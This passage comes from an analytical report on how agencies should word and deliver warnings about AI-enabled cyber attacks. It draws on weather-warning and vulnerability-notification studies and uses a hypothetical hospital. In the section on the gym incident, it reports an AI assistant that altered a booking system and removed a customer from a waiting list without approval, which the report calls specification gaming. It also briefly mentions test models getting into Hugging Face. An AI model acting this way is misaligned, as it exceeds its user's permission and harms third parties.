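Students given a probability in either form lost about a third less than those who saw only the temperature. Advice alone made no reliable difference. In a second experiment LeClerc explained the reasoning behind the advice, but the students' decisions were still no better overall. Telling a hospital to act now, without saying how likely an attack is, resembles the advice these students mostly ignored.

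It is less clear whether advice helps once people have the probability. In a third experiment, students given both advice and the probability did better than students given only the temperature, but LeClerc did not include a group with the probability alone. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) reported in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* that adding advice to the probability brought no improvement. That is plausible for a road manager who only has to choose whether to salt, but a hospital has dozens of possible defences and may need advice to know what its options are.

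Students who saw the less accurate forecasts first got no benefit from the probabilities, and their trust stayed lower even after the forecasts improved. This matters for AI forecasters because their early estimates mostly underestimated the pace of progress.

#### The exception for rare disasters

Students who saw a probability did worse than those who didn't in one situation. When the chance of freezing was only just high enough to justify salting, they salted less often. LeClerc followed this up with 294 students and a new danger, a drop to 0°F (−18°C). A special salt that protected against it cost $2,000, and a drop without that protection cost $12,000, so the threshold was again 17%. On one critical night, the chance of the drop varied between groups. The table gives the share of students who bought the salt.

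| Forecast | 10% chance | 17% chance | 24% chance | 31% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 28% | 38% | 74% | 83% |
| Temperature and percentage | 15% | 17% | 18% | 29% |
| Temperature and odds compared with a typical winter night | 41% | 65% | 91% | 91% |

At a 31% chance, nearly twice the threshold for buying the special salt, most students who saw only a forecast of 2°F bought it, while most who saw the percentage did not. An even larger share bought it when told that the odds were 13.5 times greater than on a typical night, but this comparison also led 41% of students to pay at a 10% chance, when it wasn't worth it. Each group had only about two dozen students and made this decision once, so the exact shares are uncertain, though the gap between the formats is too large to be explained by random variation.

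These results seem to conflict with the wider research. Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, gathered 327 studies and concluded that simple probability forecasts beat single predictions in almost all situations. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, adds the condition that forecasters present the probabilities well. The findings can both be true. A probability helps people tell a 10% night from a 40% night, which is most of what the road manager needs. It does harm when the number sounds small but the loss is so large that people should act anyway, as with Taylor's unlikely amber warning and the warning to the hospital.

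Hardly any of this research studied organisations. LeClerc's participants were psychology students with an average age of about 19, though they played a manager with a budget. Taylor asked members of the public about their own plans. Ripberger and colleagues found that differences between audiences were the least studied of their five main topics. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025), a review of reviews, found that most earlier reviews came from health, with a bias towards North American and European studies. A hospital's finance director, who has to justify spending to a board, may treat a 5% risk differently from a student playing for a few dollars.

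### Why 5% sounds like nothing

The hospital's 5% risk justifies spending £200,000 on protection, which is worth buying at any risk above 4%. But on the British scale, 5% is at the top of the range for "remote chance", the lowest term. A manager who read that attackers had a remote chance of taking over the network would probably not act on it.

The term also covers probabilities that call for different decisions. The software firm's 0.6% is a "remote chance" too, but the firm shouldn't buy the package on its own account. The scale suits analysts who want to say what they expect to happen. But the package would save the hospital 25 times what it costs if a successful attack came, so the hospital's decision depends on differences within the scale's lowest range.

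The agency could therefore give the probability together with the threshold above which acting is worthwhile, for example "about 5%, and this protection is worth its cost at anything above 4%". LeClerc's students rarely worked out such a threshold even though they had both figures, and few hospital managers are likely to do so either.

A comparison also helps, such as saying that the hospital is about eight times as likely as the software firm to suffer a successful attack. LeClerc's results suggest that this would get more attention than the percentage but would also persuade some organisations to spend too much, so the warning should give both.

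The choice of period also matters. The 5% already allows for a 40% chance that no criminal group gets the capability in time. If some do, the hospital's risk in the first year is about 1 in 12. If that risk stayed the same each year, the chance of at least one successful attack in five years would be 1 − (11/12)⁵, or 35%. This figure is rough, because attackers and defences will both change over five years, but it is a fairer basis than a single year's risk for deciding whether to replace a system that the hospital would otherwise keep for a decade.

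### What it costs to admit doubt

Agencies may worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the figure, another saw it with a range, and another read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Readers then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

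| Version | Trust in the figure | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically clear difference to either kind of trust, but the verbal statement reduced both. Across the four online experiments combined, a range did slightly reduce trust in the figure, by 0.15 standard deviations, while a verbal statement reduced it by 0.55. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 people read a live BBC News story about unemployment. Those who saw a range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians no less.

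Small differences in wording had some effect. Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers didn't notice the uncertainty. In one experiment, readers trusted a number less when it was given as a range without a central figure or in a "plus or minus" format, but not when it was given as a central figure followed by a range. For AISI's April result, this would mean writing that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and that its true success rate was probably between 11% and 60%. A general caution that results may vary would reduce trust more and give the reader less information. Ripberger and colleagues likewise found that sweeping statements that nobody can know the future may undermine trust in a forecast.

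The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues concerned facts about the present, so they apply more directly to test results than to the forecaster's 60%. The evidence on forecasts is more encouraging. In the road-salting game, students who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts more. Experience may explain the difference. LeClerc's students watched forecasts miss night after night, and a stated 25% chance makes a mild night look less like a mistake. Hospitals seldom get such regular feedback on AI warnings, so an agency that is honest about uncertainty should probably expect to lose little trust, but not count on gaining any.

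### "Not years, it is months"

The best-known sentence in the June statement by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies is "The timeline is not years, it is months." It follows a prediction that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. Later, the agencies use "months, not years" to describe how quickly an organisation's assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), the Australian agency's summary, repeats only this second, milder point. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, citing the Guardian, reported that models able to take down governments and businesses were only months away. Depending on which version it read, a hospital could have concluded that it should review its plans more often or that AI models would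 soon be able to take down governments.

The sentence leaves these questions open:

- Months until what? It could be the release of more capable models, their use by criminals, or the first serious harm. Those events could be a year or more apart.
- For whom? A bank with a security team on duty all night has more time than a hospital with an old remote-access system.
- How many months? The hospital needs six weeks to add a login check and nine months to replace the system, so it can't tell which of them it has time for.
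- How likely? The agencies give no probability, and the flat wording sounds like certainty.
- How sure are they, and on what evidence?

A rewrite has to choose one event, and only the agencies know which they had in mind. Using the forecaster's illustrative estimate from December 2026, the sentence could become:

> It is likely (about 60%) that by early December 2027 some criminal groups will be able to use an AI agent, without a skilled person steering it, to take over a company network that has standard automated defences but no security team monitoring it. Our confidence is low. Reasonable estimates run from about 35% to 80%, mainly because we do not know how quickly criminals can turn a newly released model into a working attack.

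The original sentence is easier to remember, and the heads of six agencies in five countries would have found it much easier to agree on than a percentage. An agency could use it as a headline and put the longer version directly below. The longer version lets the hospital see whether its network fits the description and lets the forecaster's colleagues know what to watch for. Somebody could also check in December 2027 whether it came true, whereas the original will be hard to prove wrong at any date.

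### The case against numbers

Giving a number can make a forecaster seem to know more than she does. Her calculation gave 59%, but publishing that figure would imply that she could distinguish it from 58%, when her colleagues' estimates differ by more than 40 percentage points. Rounding the figure and giving a range solve most of this problem. A harder problem is that her 60% comes from multiplying a few judgements, but looks the same as a weather service's well-tested 60% chance of rain. The agency has to say which kind of number it is giving, which is another reason to state confidence separately. Replacing the number with "likely" wouldn't help, because the word would rest on the same judgements and make them harder to question.

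It may also be impractical to give a number for every effect on every recipient. Taylor doubted that public impact-based warnings could include numerical probabilities, because such warnings don't depend on a consistent threshold such as a wind speed. The Met Office has since attached a percentage to each of its likelihood levels, so it is not impossible. An agency issuing AI alerts could give a probability for what attackers will be able to do, where it has some evidence, but not for whether they will choose a particular hospital, where it has almost none.

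Readers also misread numbers. Many people can't say what a 30% chance of rain refers to, although Ripberger and colleagues cite evidence that they understand the 30% well enough and are unsure what event it describes. "A 60% chance of AI attacks" would be unclear in the same way, and naming the attackers, the target and the date would remove most of the ambiguity. People also compare a forecast with the previous one, so a risk that has fallen to "moderate" worries them less than one that has risen to "moderate". Some people interpret a probability to fit what they already believe. More numerate people seem more prone to this, but vague words make it easier for everyone.

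A deadline can also mislead readers about when to be ready. Two studies in the review found that both experts and the public tend to expect an event towards the end of the forecast period. A manager who reads "by early December 2027" may plan to be ready that autumn, although the hospital ought to be ready by mid-April. The forecast should therefore give the earliest plausible date as well as the final one.

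## Writing the warning so that readers know what to do

The hospital's managers would now know that their risk of a successful attack is about 5%, and how sure the agency is of that figure. They would still not know what such an attack would do to the hospital, or what their IT staff should do first. Impact text describes what a hazard will do to readers, and behavioural advice explains how to respond. Weather researchers have tested both. In most of their experiments, people who read impact text were somewhat more willing to act, but a large experiment with real warnings found no such effect.

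### Experiments with imaginary storms

Casteel (2016), in *Communicating Increased Risk*, studied a decision similar to one an organisation would make. In three experiments, participants played a plant manager who had to decide whether to shut the plant and have employees shelter from a tornado. They read standard and impact-based warnings and made decisions at three points in each. Both kinds of warning gave the same information up to the first point, and the decisions there did not differ. Participants became more likely to close the plant and order people to shelter only after reading the extra text in the impact-based version.

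According to Weyrich's thesis *To act or not to act* (2020), all the warnings included advice to take shelter, so the advice can't explain the difference. But the extra text covered the hazard and the source of the information as well as the impact, and we can't tell from Casteel's results which part mattered. The participants were students, and Weyrich notes that those studying emergency management at graduate level responded the same way as undergraduates in psychology or communication, which suggests that expertise made little difference. But a real manager would have to explain the lost production if the tornado missed.

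Meléndez-Landaverde, Werner and Verkade (2020), in *Exploring protective decision-making in the context of impact-based flood warnings*, recruited 338 people in Europe through an online marketplace and put them in a wider range of roles, such as factory manager, restaurant owner and taxi driver. Half read flood warnings with impact text and half read the same warnings without it. Both versions contained advice. They then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to close the factory, stop driving the taxi and so on. Impact text raised the average rating in all eight scenarios analysed.

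The restaurant owners and taxi drivers were the least willing to act. Their ratings averaged about 4 without impact text and almost 6 with it. They had their own income to lose, and their warnings gave the lowest chances of rain, 25% and 35%, so either factor could have made them reluctant. The hospital has both problems, since protection is expensive and the attack is unlikely. Encouragingly, impact text raised ratings by about 1.7 points in these two scenarios, compared with 1.2 where the chance of rain was above 50%. However, even the 25% chance of rain is much higher than the 5% chance of an attack on the hospital.

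In an earlier study, *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions*, Potter, Kreft and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,364 New Zealanders about an imaginary windstorm. Half read a warning about wind speed and half read one about impacts. Those who read about impacts were more concerned and better understood what the wind might do, but they did not plan to do more about it. However, Weyrich reports that they were more likely to look for other information and less likely to say they would do nothing differently. Neither warning contained advice, so some readers may have been worried without knowing what to do.

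#### Separating impact text from advice

Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues (2018) tested impact descriptions and behavioural advice, separately and together, in *Effects of Impact-Based Warnings and Behavioral Recommendations for Extreme Weather Events*. They asked 1,219 people in German-speaking Switzerland to imagine receiving a thunderstorm warning on a hike, and analysed 1,121 responses. The standard warning gave the storm's direction, wind speed, hail and rainfall. The impact text listed effects such as falling trees and flash floods, and the advice included seeking shelter in a building or car. These figures, from Weyrich's full account, are average levels of agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

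| Statement | Standard warning | With advice | With impact text | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would stop the hike at once | 3.86 | 3.95 | 4.01 | 4.22 |
| It is clear how I should change my behaviour | 3.83 | 4.17 | 3.95 | 4.26 |
| I understand the threats to my safety | 3.92 | 4.21 | 4.05 | 4.29 |
| The warning makes me concerned | 3.34 | 3.54 | 3.50 | 3.74 |

Advice alone made it much clearer to people how to respond, but it raised their willingness to stop by only 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. When the warning already had impact text, adding advice raised willingness by 0.21. Advice seems to work best when the warning also gives a reason to follow it. Even impact text and advice together raised willingness by only 0.36, so better wording is unlikely to transform how people respond to a warning.

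Some of the Swiss experts the researchers interviewed feared that longer warnings would overwhelm people, or that very general advice would make a warning look ridiculous. But participants rated the longest version the clearest and most credible. This only partly addresses the experts' concerns, because each participant read a single message, while the hospital's head of IT may have a dozen to read.

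#### How frightening to be

Making a warning more alarming eventually stops helping. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *The Influence of Consequence-Based Messages on Public Responses to Tornado Warnings*, ran two surveys in tornado-prone parts of the United States. People were more willing to protect themselves when the warning described worse consequences, but only up to a threshold. In another American experiment reviewed by Weyrich, deliberately scary tornado warnings did not change what people intended to do, and people found them less credible than ordinary ones.

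An agency warning a hospital about an attack can describe lost patient records and postponed operations in plain words. Calling the attack "catastrophic" would add little, and might make the agency less credible to readers who have seen the word before.

### A winter of real wind warnings

All these people were responding to imaginary storms. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* (Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues, 2020) tested impact text in warnings about real storms. From December 2018 to February 2019, a Swiss weather app sent its users wind warnings with or without impact text, chosen at random. Each warning linked to a short survey, and the researchers analysed 2,615 responses.

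Of these people, 1,426 said the wind would put them at risk or affect their plans. About 61% of them had already changed or cancelled an activity, 30% still planned to, and 9% were doing nothing. Impact text made no detectable difference to how strongly they responded (p = 0.963, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large 96% of the time).

People responded more strongly to severe warnings than to moderate ones, and more strongly if they read the warning during the wind or up to six hours before it than if they read it earlier. The researchers concluded that fear drives behaviour when danger is close, and that a standard warning is frightening enough on its own. The timing result is weaker evidence than it looks, because their scale gave completed actions higher scores than planned ones. Somebody who answered twelve hours ahead had had less time to act, so would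 probably score lower even with firm plans to stay at home.

#### Why the results differ

If real fear cancels the effect of impact text, the same text should work better in an imaginary storm. The Swiss team checked this by repeating their experiment as a hypothetical scenario with an almost identical set-up. *Do intentions indicate actual behaviour?* (Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues, 2020) reports that the effect of impact text did not differ significantly between the real warnings and the scenario. This counts against the fear explanation and suggests that something else about the app's warnings was responsible.

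Both versions of the app's warnings contained advice, and the team suggested that a standard warning without advice might have done worse in the comparison. That is possible, but Casteel's plant managers and the flood participants also received advice in both versions, and impact text still made a difference. The hikers who received both impact text and advice were more willing to stop than those who received only advice.

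The team's other suggestions are more convincing. The app added little impact text, and there was no very severe wind that winter. The participants had also chosen to install a weather app, so they may already have known what a strong wind does. The researchers also analysed behaviour only for people who said the warning was relevant to them. If impact text had persuaded more people that a warning was relevant, this analysis would have missed it.

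Impact text is therefore most likely to help when it tells readers something they couldn't have worked out for themselves. The hospital's managers can imagine a day without computers, but they may not realise that an old login page could cause one, so the warning should connect the two. They will also discuss the warning in a meeting, weeks or months before any attack, which makes them more like the calm participants in a scenario than like somebody who can hear the wind. But no experiment has tested impact text on managers with real budgets.

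### Comparing the texts of four alerts

We can compare an alert with the experimental warnings by the information it gives about impacts and actions. Readers also need to know whether the alert is meant for them, when to act, what evidence supports it and when it stops applying. The table compares four alerts from 2026.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 15 April, before the other alerts. The Five Eyes statement of 22 June warned of "months", not years. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) followed on 6 July. The same agency's notice of 11 August 2026 concerned an AI assistant that had interfered with a gym's booking system.

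| | Five Eyes, June | Singapore, April | Australia, July | Australia, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | "Major operational and financial crises" | Attackers exploit flaws sooner; nothing on what that does to services | Data theft, extortion or disruption | A customer lost a place on a waiting list |
| Recipient | Business leaders in general | Organisations in general | Government, critical infrastructure and large enterprises | Individuals, and organisations that run online services or develop software |
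| Action | Five general ones, such as limiting unnecessary access | Six immediate and twelve longer-term measures, such as a second login check for administrators | Nineteen, such as listing all internet-facing services every day | Have a person review and approve what an AI agent does |
| Deadline | None | "Immediate" or "longer term" | Immediate, short, medium or long term | None |
| Evidence | None cited | Unnamed reports of what the models can do | None cited | A news report of one incident |

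None of the four alerts has an expiry date, and none of the three about attackers cites a test result. All four give more space to advice than to impacts. In the hiking experiment, the group given advice but no description of impacts knew much better how to respond but was hardly more willing to do so. If the same is true of organisations, these alerts are better at informing readers who already intend to act than at persuading others to act.

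Singapore's agency was unusually frank about its evidence, writing that it had seen no sign of anyone misusing the models' new capabilities. This was useful in April, but it would have falsely reassured anyone who found the advisory in September, after other agencies had begun to describe attacks. An expiry date would have prevented this. The advisory also suggests an alternative for organisations whose systems cannot support a second login check, which is to allow connections only from approved addresses. Old hospital systems often have such limitations, and their owners have a reason to stop reading if the advice offers no alternative.

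Readers who see "immediate" know when to start but not when to finish. The hospital in the example needs six weeks to add a login check to its remote-access system, so it could follow Singapore's advice promptly and still not know whether it would be ready in time. Australia's four headings make the order clearer, but a hospital can't tell whether "short-term" means two weeks or three months.

Australia's July guidance is the most useful of the four to a hospital, mainly because it advises boards to make some decisions in advance. It recommends that boards accept that internet-facing services will sometimes be briefly unavailable while staff install urgent updates, and that they become less willing to run such services on software the supplier no longer supports. IT staff often delay an update because they expect complaints if the booking system goes down at noon. If the board has already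 accepted that risk, staff can install the update the same day. The guidance also recommends putting a named executive in charge of the risks from AI.

The warning's drawback is that it lists nineteen actions. A large bank can give each one to a different team, but a hospital may have four people for all of them. Several also begin with "consider". A health agency could probably help more hospitals by picking the three actions that matter most to them.

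### When the hazard is the organisation's own software

In the gym incident, which involved no attacker, the user wanted a place in a class. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, an AI assistant changed a booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had not approved either step. The agency calls this specification gaming, which means achieving a goal in a way the user did not intend.

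The notice shows that describing a concrete impact can work well. Most people understand what it would mean to lose a place on a waiting list because of somebody else's software, and a hospital manager can imagine it happening to a patient. A reader can also act the same day on the main advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk tasks and have a person approve what they do.

But a hospital could face this hazard in two ways. A patient's AI assistant might tamper with the hospital's booking system from outside, or the hospital's own scheduling agent might move patients around to meet a target. The notice advises organisations that run online services to scan their software for flaws and check users' identities, which helps with the patient's assistant. Its advice on restricting agents is mainly for individuals. For more protection, it refers organisations to the July guidance, which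 is mostly about malicious attackers. A hospital with its own agent would do better with *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the notice also mentions. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote that guide with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts.

Warnings about an organisation's own agents can be simpler than warnings about attackers. The hospital does not have to guess what criminals will do, and it can reduce the hazard itself by removing the agent's permission to change bookings. That costs little and is easy to reverse. One sentence might be enough: "If you use an AI agent that can change patient bookings, make it ask a member of staff first."

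An earlier Australian notice was less clear. After AI models that OpenAI was testing got into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote on 24 July that agents could introduce new security risks. It also called them a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. Both statements may be true, but together they could leave a hospital unsure whether the agency wanted it to use more agents or fewer. Advice on the benefits of AI would be better in a separate document.

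The August notice came out one day after the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported the gym incident. That was fast, but the agency was reacting to the news. Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026) reports that in September the agency's head, Abigail Bradshaw, said Australia still lacked a formal early warning system for AI.

### "Getting the basics right"

The Five Eyes agencies wrote twice in their statement that success would come from "getting the basics right". Their five actions are to limit access to systems, install updates faster, deal with old systems, control who can log in, and prepare for incidents. In October, Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, similarly urged people to update their computers and "harden their systems", The Straits Times reported.

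This is sound advice. CISA found that the new attack tools use familiar techniques and flaws, so familiar defences should still work against them. The basics also protect against ordinary criminals, and they remain worthwhile even if the forecasts about AI are wrong. An agency that knows little about its readers' networks can recommend them without much risk of harm.

The Five Eyes statement gives readers no reason to change the order of their work. Suppose the hospital's IT team is moving the maternity ward to new software this month, replacing old laptops next month and reviewing remote access in the autumn. The head of IT reads the statement and agrees with all five actions, most of which are already on her list. She hasn't ignored the warning, but nothing in it indicates that remote access should come before the laptops, so she carries on as planned.

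The agencies anticipated part of this objection, writing that the actions "are not new, but are now urgent". Under the cost-loss rule, this could mean that old measures have become worth buying because attackers have improved. The login check and night-time monitoring are worthwhile for the hospital only if its risk is above 4%. If the risk was 3% last year, the hospital was right to turn them down, but at 5% it should reconsider.

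That is a good reply to anyone who complains that the advice is old. But it doesn't help the head of IT much, because calling all five actions urgent doesn't change their order of priority. The statement calls on leaders to reassess "long-standing trade-offs", but it doesn't name one. A sentence such as "Look again at the security projects you turned down last year" would have been just as general and more useful.

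A security advisory in May told Australian government bodies to meet existing security requirements before adopting frontier AI for defence, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. An IT manager who had planned to buy an AI security product that month would have known to put it off until those requirements were met. The Five Eyes statement, a month later, told defenders that they must use AI as attackers do, but didn't say whether they should put the security basics in place first.

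The Five Eyes agencies were writing to the leaders of every kind of organisation in five countries, so they couldn't discuss one hospital's login page. Their statement also urges leaders to give their security staff authority and resources. A head of IT could take it to her board to support a request for money, and there the six senior signatures may help her more than a detailed list would. But a general statement needs a more specific warning to follow it.

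### A warning for the hospital

A health or cyber agency could send this 120-word warning in December 2026 to hospitals like the one in the example. Its figures are the illustrative ones used earlier.

> This warning is for hospitals with an old remote-access system that anyone on the internet can reach. Criminals using AI agents could take over your network, cutting off patient records and forcing you to postpone operations and divert ambulances. This could happen from mid-April 2027, and we estimate a 5% chance of it by December 2028 (plausible range 2–10%). The measures below are worth their cost if the chance is above 4%. This week, close internet ports that nobody needs. By 12 April, add a second login check and night-time monitoring. Allow six weeks, and postpone other IT projects if necessary. In November, an AI agent took over a hardened but unmonitored test network in all 12 runs.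 This warning expires on 30 June 2027.

The 5% covers the period to December 2028 because criminals might not have a capable agent until December 2027 and might then take up to a year to choose this hospital. By the end of June 2027, the agency should know whether open-weight models have caught up as quickly as AISI's estimate implies, and can write a new warning if they have.

The support for each part varies a good deal.

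| Part of the warning | Finding behind it | How far it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The first line says who should read on | Almost half the app users whom Weyrich and colleagues studied said a real wind warning would not affect them | Indirectly; nobody compared warnings with and without such a line |
| Effects on patients | Impact text made Casteel's plant managers and the participants of Meléndez-Landaverde and colleagues more willing to act | Moderately; the experiment with real wind warnings found no effect |
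| The earliest date | People tend to expect an event late in the forecast period | Fairly well, since experts made the same mistake |
| Probability with a range | Students made better decisions with probabilities, and ranges cost little trust | Fairly well, though few of these studies involved organisations |
| The 4% threshold | Students who saw only a percentage protected themselves too little against a rare disaster | By inference; the students did not see a worked-out threshold |
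| Actions | Advice combined with impact text made hikers most willing to stop, as Weyrich and colleagues found | Fairly well for combining the two; nobody tested dates for finishing, or advice to postpone other work |
| The test result | In both the hiking and the wind study, people who found a warning credible were more likely to act | Weakly; citing a test may not make a warning more credible |
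| The expiry date | No experiment; forecasts of AI capability have gone out of date within months | By reasoning alone |

The warning does not recommend replacing the remote-access system. A hospital that started in December would not finish until September 2027, long after the danger could begin, and a head of IT usually can't approve the cost. The agency should recommend the replacement in a separate letter to the people who control the budget.

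## Choosing who sends the warning, who gets it and whether it binds

A health agency could publish its 120-word warning online or phone the hospitals whose login pages it can see from the internet. A minister could sign the warning, or a regulator could turn it into an order. Most studies of wording tested students or members of the public, but there is evidence from organisations on these choices. Computer scientists have told some owners of flawed systems about the flaw, told others later or not at all, and checked over the internet who fixed it.

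### Telling owners about their own machines

Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, became public in April 2014 and got worldwide publicity. Three weeks later, researchers scanning the internet still found it on more than 200,000 servers. They randomly split the roughly 4,600 network contacts responsible into two halves and emailed them lists of their flawed machines with a link to a repair guide, the first half on 28 April and the second on 7 May. Just before the second mailing, 39.5% of the first group had repaired at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of those still waiting, who caught up after they were emailed.

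Seventeen of the operators answered a short survey, and all had known about Heartbleed and started repairs before the email came. They most often explained the remaining flawed machines by saying that they did not control them directly or that their scans had missed them. Seventeen friendly replies are weak evidence, but they suggest that the list of machines was the useful part of the email. A head of IT who has read five alerts about AI may likewise learn little from a sixth unless it identifies a server she had overlooked.

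In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) tested who should deliver security warnings. They found industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, and firewalls that left machines exposed over IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. They emailed some network operators directly, gave other cases to national cyber response teams, and asked US-CERT, the American government's team, to distribute the rest. The table gives the share of contacts who had fixed at least one machine after two days.

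| Flaw | Detailed email to the operator | Through national teams | Through US-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured firewalls | 9.8% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Exposed industrial control systems | 6.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Contacts whose cases went through US-CERT did no better than those who got no notice. The researchers suspected that US-CERT had never forwarded the reports, and one national team told them it had received nothing. Direct emails worked best, but even in the most successful group no more than 18% of contacts had acted after two weeks. Most operators who did act left some machines unrepaired. No kind of notice made a significant difference for a third flaw, in servers that attackers use to flood other networks with traffic. Earlier campaigns had already told many of those servers' owners about the problem.

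#### Who signs the letter

A German experiment had much better results. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) looked for websites that used Google's visitor statistics without a privacy setting that data protection law requires. They wrote to most of the 4,594 owners and left a control group alone. The message came by letter or email, from a private individual, a university computer science group or a university law group. It described the problem as a privacy issue, a breach of the law, or a breach that could lead to a fine.

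| Version of the message | Share of owners who fixed the problem within about five weeks |
|---|---|
| Letter | 44% |
| Email | 34% |
| From the law group | 45% |
| From a private individual | 40% |
| From the computer science group | 39% |
| Mentions fines | 50% |
| Mentions the law only | 43% |
| Mentions privacy only | 30% |
| No message | 7% |

After two months and one reminder, 56.6% of the owners who received a message had fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of the control group. The rate was 76.3% for the most successful combination, a letter from the law group, and 33.9% for emails from computer scientists about privacy.

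The sender mattered less than the framing. The computer scientists did no better than an unknown member of the public, and the only statistically clear difference between senders was between the computer scientists and the lawyers. The lawyers may have done well because the message was about the law. If so, a hospital might take a warning about postponed operations more seriously from a health regulator than from a cyber agency it has never dealt with, though nobody has tested this.

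A sender also has to be believable. When Li and colleagues had their emails translated into German and Dutch, fewer recipients made repairs. Some suspected a scam because they didn't expect an American university to write to them in their own language. Maass and colleagues gave owners a website where they could check the problem themselves, and nearly half used it.

These results probably overstate what a letter can do for a hospital. The team chose a problem that was easy to fix and that no owner had a good reason to keep. Among owners who fixed it after using the checking tool, the fastest quarter took less than four minutes from their first check, whereas the hospital needs six weeks to add a login check.

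#### Messages that never arrive

In another experiment, published in 2016, researchers sent 35,832 reports about flaws in websites, and only 2,064 (5.8%) got through. When an owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. A reliable list of addresses could have multiplied the number of readers by 17, whereas better wording could only have raised the repair rate among those who read the report.

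Maass and colleagues avoided the problem by looking up every address by hand, which took about 75 seconds per site. German law helped by requiring almost all website owners to publish their contact details, but the difficulty remains elsewhere. *Make notifications great again*, a study of several large campaigns, lists failure to identify the recipient as the first thing that goes wrong, followed by messages that people distrust, overlook or misunderstand. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still describes finding reliable contacts at scale as an open challenge, and AI tools that find thousands of new flaws will make it harder.

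A contact address is only useful if the person who reads the message passes it on. Li and colleagues emailed some of the contacts who had not replied again after a month, but this made no difference. They concluded that these contacts were probably the wrong people, or were unable or unwilling to act. Even security agencies can fail to pass reports on. Luta Security, which advises on handling reports of flaws, notes that login keys belonging to CISA sat in a public code library for six months, and blames missing procedures for routing and escalating such reports.

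### CISA's ransomware notices

CISA has run the largest official programme of this kind since early 2023. It scans the internet for devices with flaws that gangs commonly use in ransomware attacks, which lock an organisation's data until it pays. According to CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)*, regional staff then phone or email the owner with the device's make and model, its internet address, how CISA found it and how to reduce the risk. Owners can check that the notice is genuine.

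In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 notices to operators of critical infrastructure. CIO Dive reported that in 852 cases (49%) the owner installed an update, added another protection or took the device offline. CISA had no control group, so these figures don't show how many of those owners would have acted anyway. In the Heartbleed experiment, about 27% of operators who got no email made repairs. If the same share of CISA's recipients would have acted without a notice, the notices would account for a little under half of the 852 cases.

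A sister programme warns organisations of early signs of a ransomware attack on their networks. CISA sent 2,131 of these notices in 2024 up to November, nearly double the 2023 total, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DeGrazia, in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, puts the total since late 2022 at more than 4,300 and the damage potentially prevented at $9 billion. That is about $2 million per notice, but the damage estimate depends on a guess about what the intruders would have done next. Neither the count nor the estimate shows how many recipients acted.

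The CISA notices are the best model for the hospital warning. An agency that can find hospitals' remote-access systems with a scan doesn't need to ask hospitals what they run. Attackers can run the same scan, so the results add less to the danger than a secret inventory would. If 200 hospitals had the old system, calling each for half an hour would take 100 hours of staff time, which is a small amount of work for reaching the people responsible. However, a scan doesn't show how badly each hospital would suffer.

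### A letter, a statement or an order

Most of the 2026 alerts were advice, but governments also sent more forceful messages. The American directive described earlier, for example, is an order with repair deadlines starting at three days.

| | Open letter | Regulators' statement | Binding order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | UK technology secretary Liz Kendall, 15 April | Financial Conduct Authority, Bank of England and Treasury | CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, 10 June |
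| Recipients | All UK businesses | Regulated financial firms | US federal civilian agencies |
| Content | Discuss cyber risk at board level, rehearse for incidents, consider certification and insurance | Prepare for AI-driven attacks under existing resilience rules | Fix flaws by set deadlines |
| If the recipient does nothing | The letter carries no penalty | A supervisor can ask why, under those rules | The agency is in breach |

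Kendall's letter was easy to send and could reach anyone. She told firms that criminals would target "ordinary companies, of every size, in every sector", according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. Her most useful advice may have been to use the NCSC's Early Warning service, because an agency can directly warn organisations that have signed up and given their contact details.

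The statement by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury introduces no new expectations, as a footnote explains. Its force comes from rules that already bind the firms. The statement tells firms that their spending decisions should reflect the growing danger, including from systems whose suppliers no longer support them. A bank's head of IT could take that sentence to her board with the regulators' authority behind it. The hospital's head of IT, who has to ask for £400,000 to replace a remote-access system, would benefit from a similar sentence from a health regulator.

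#### When to compel

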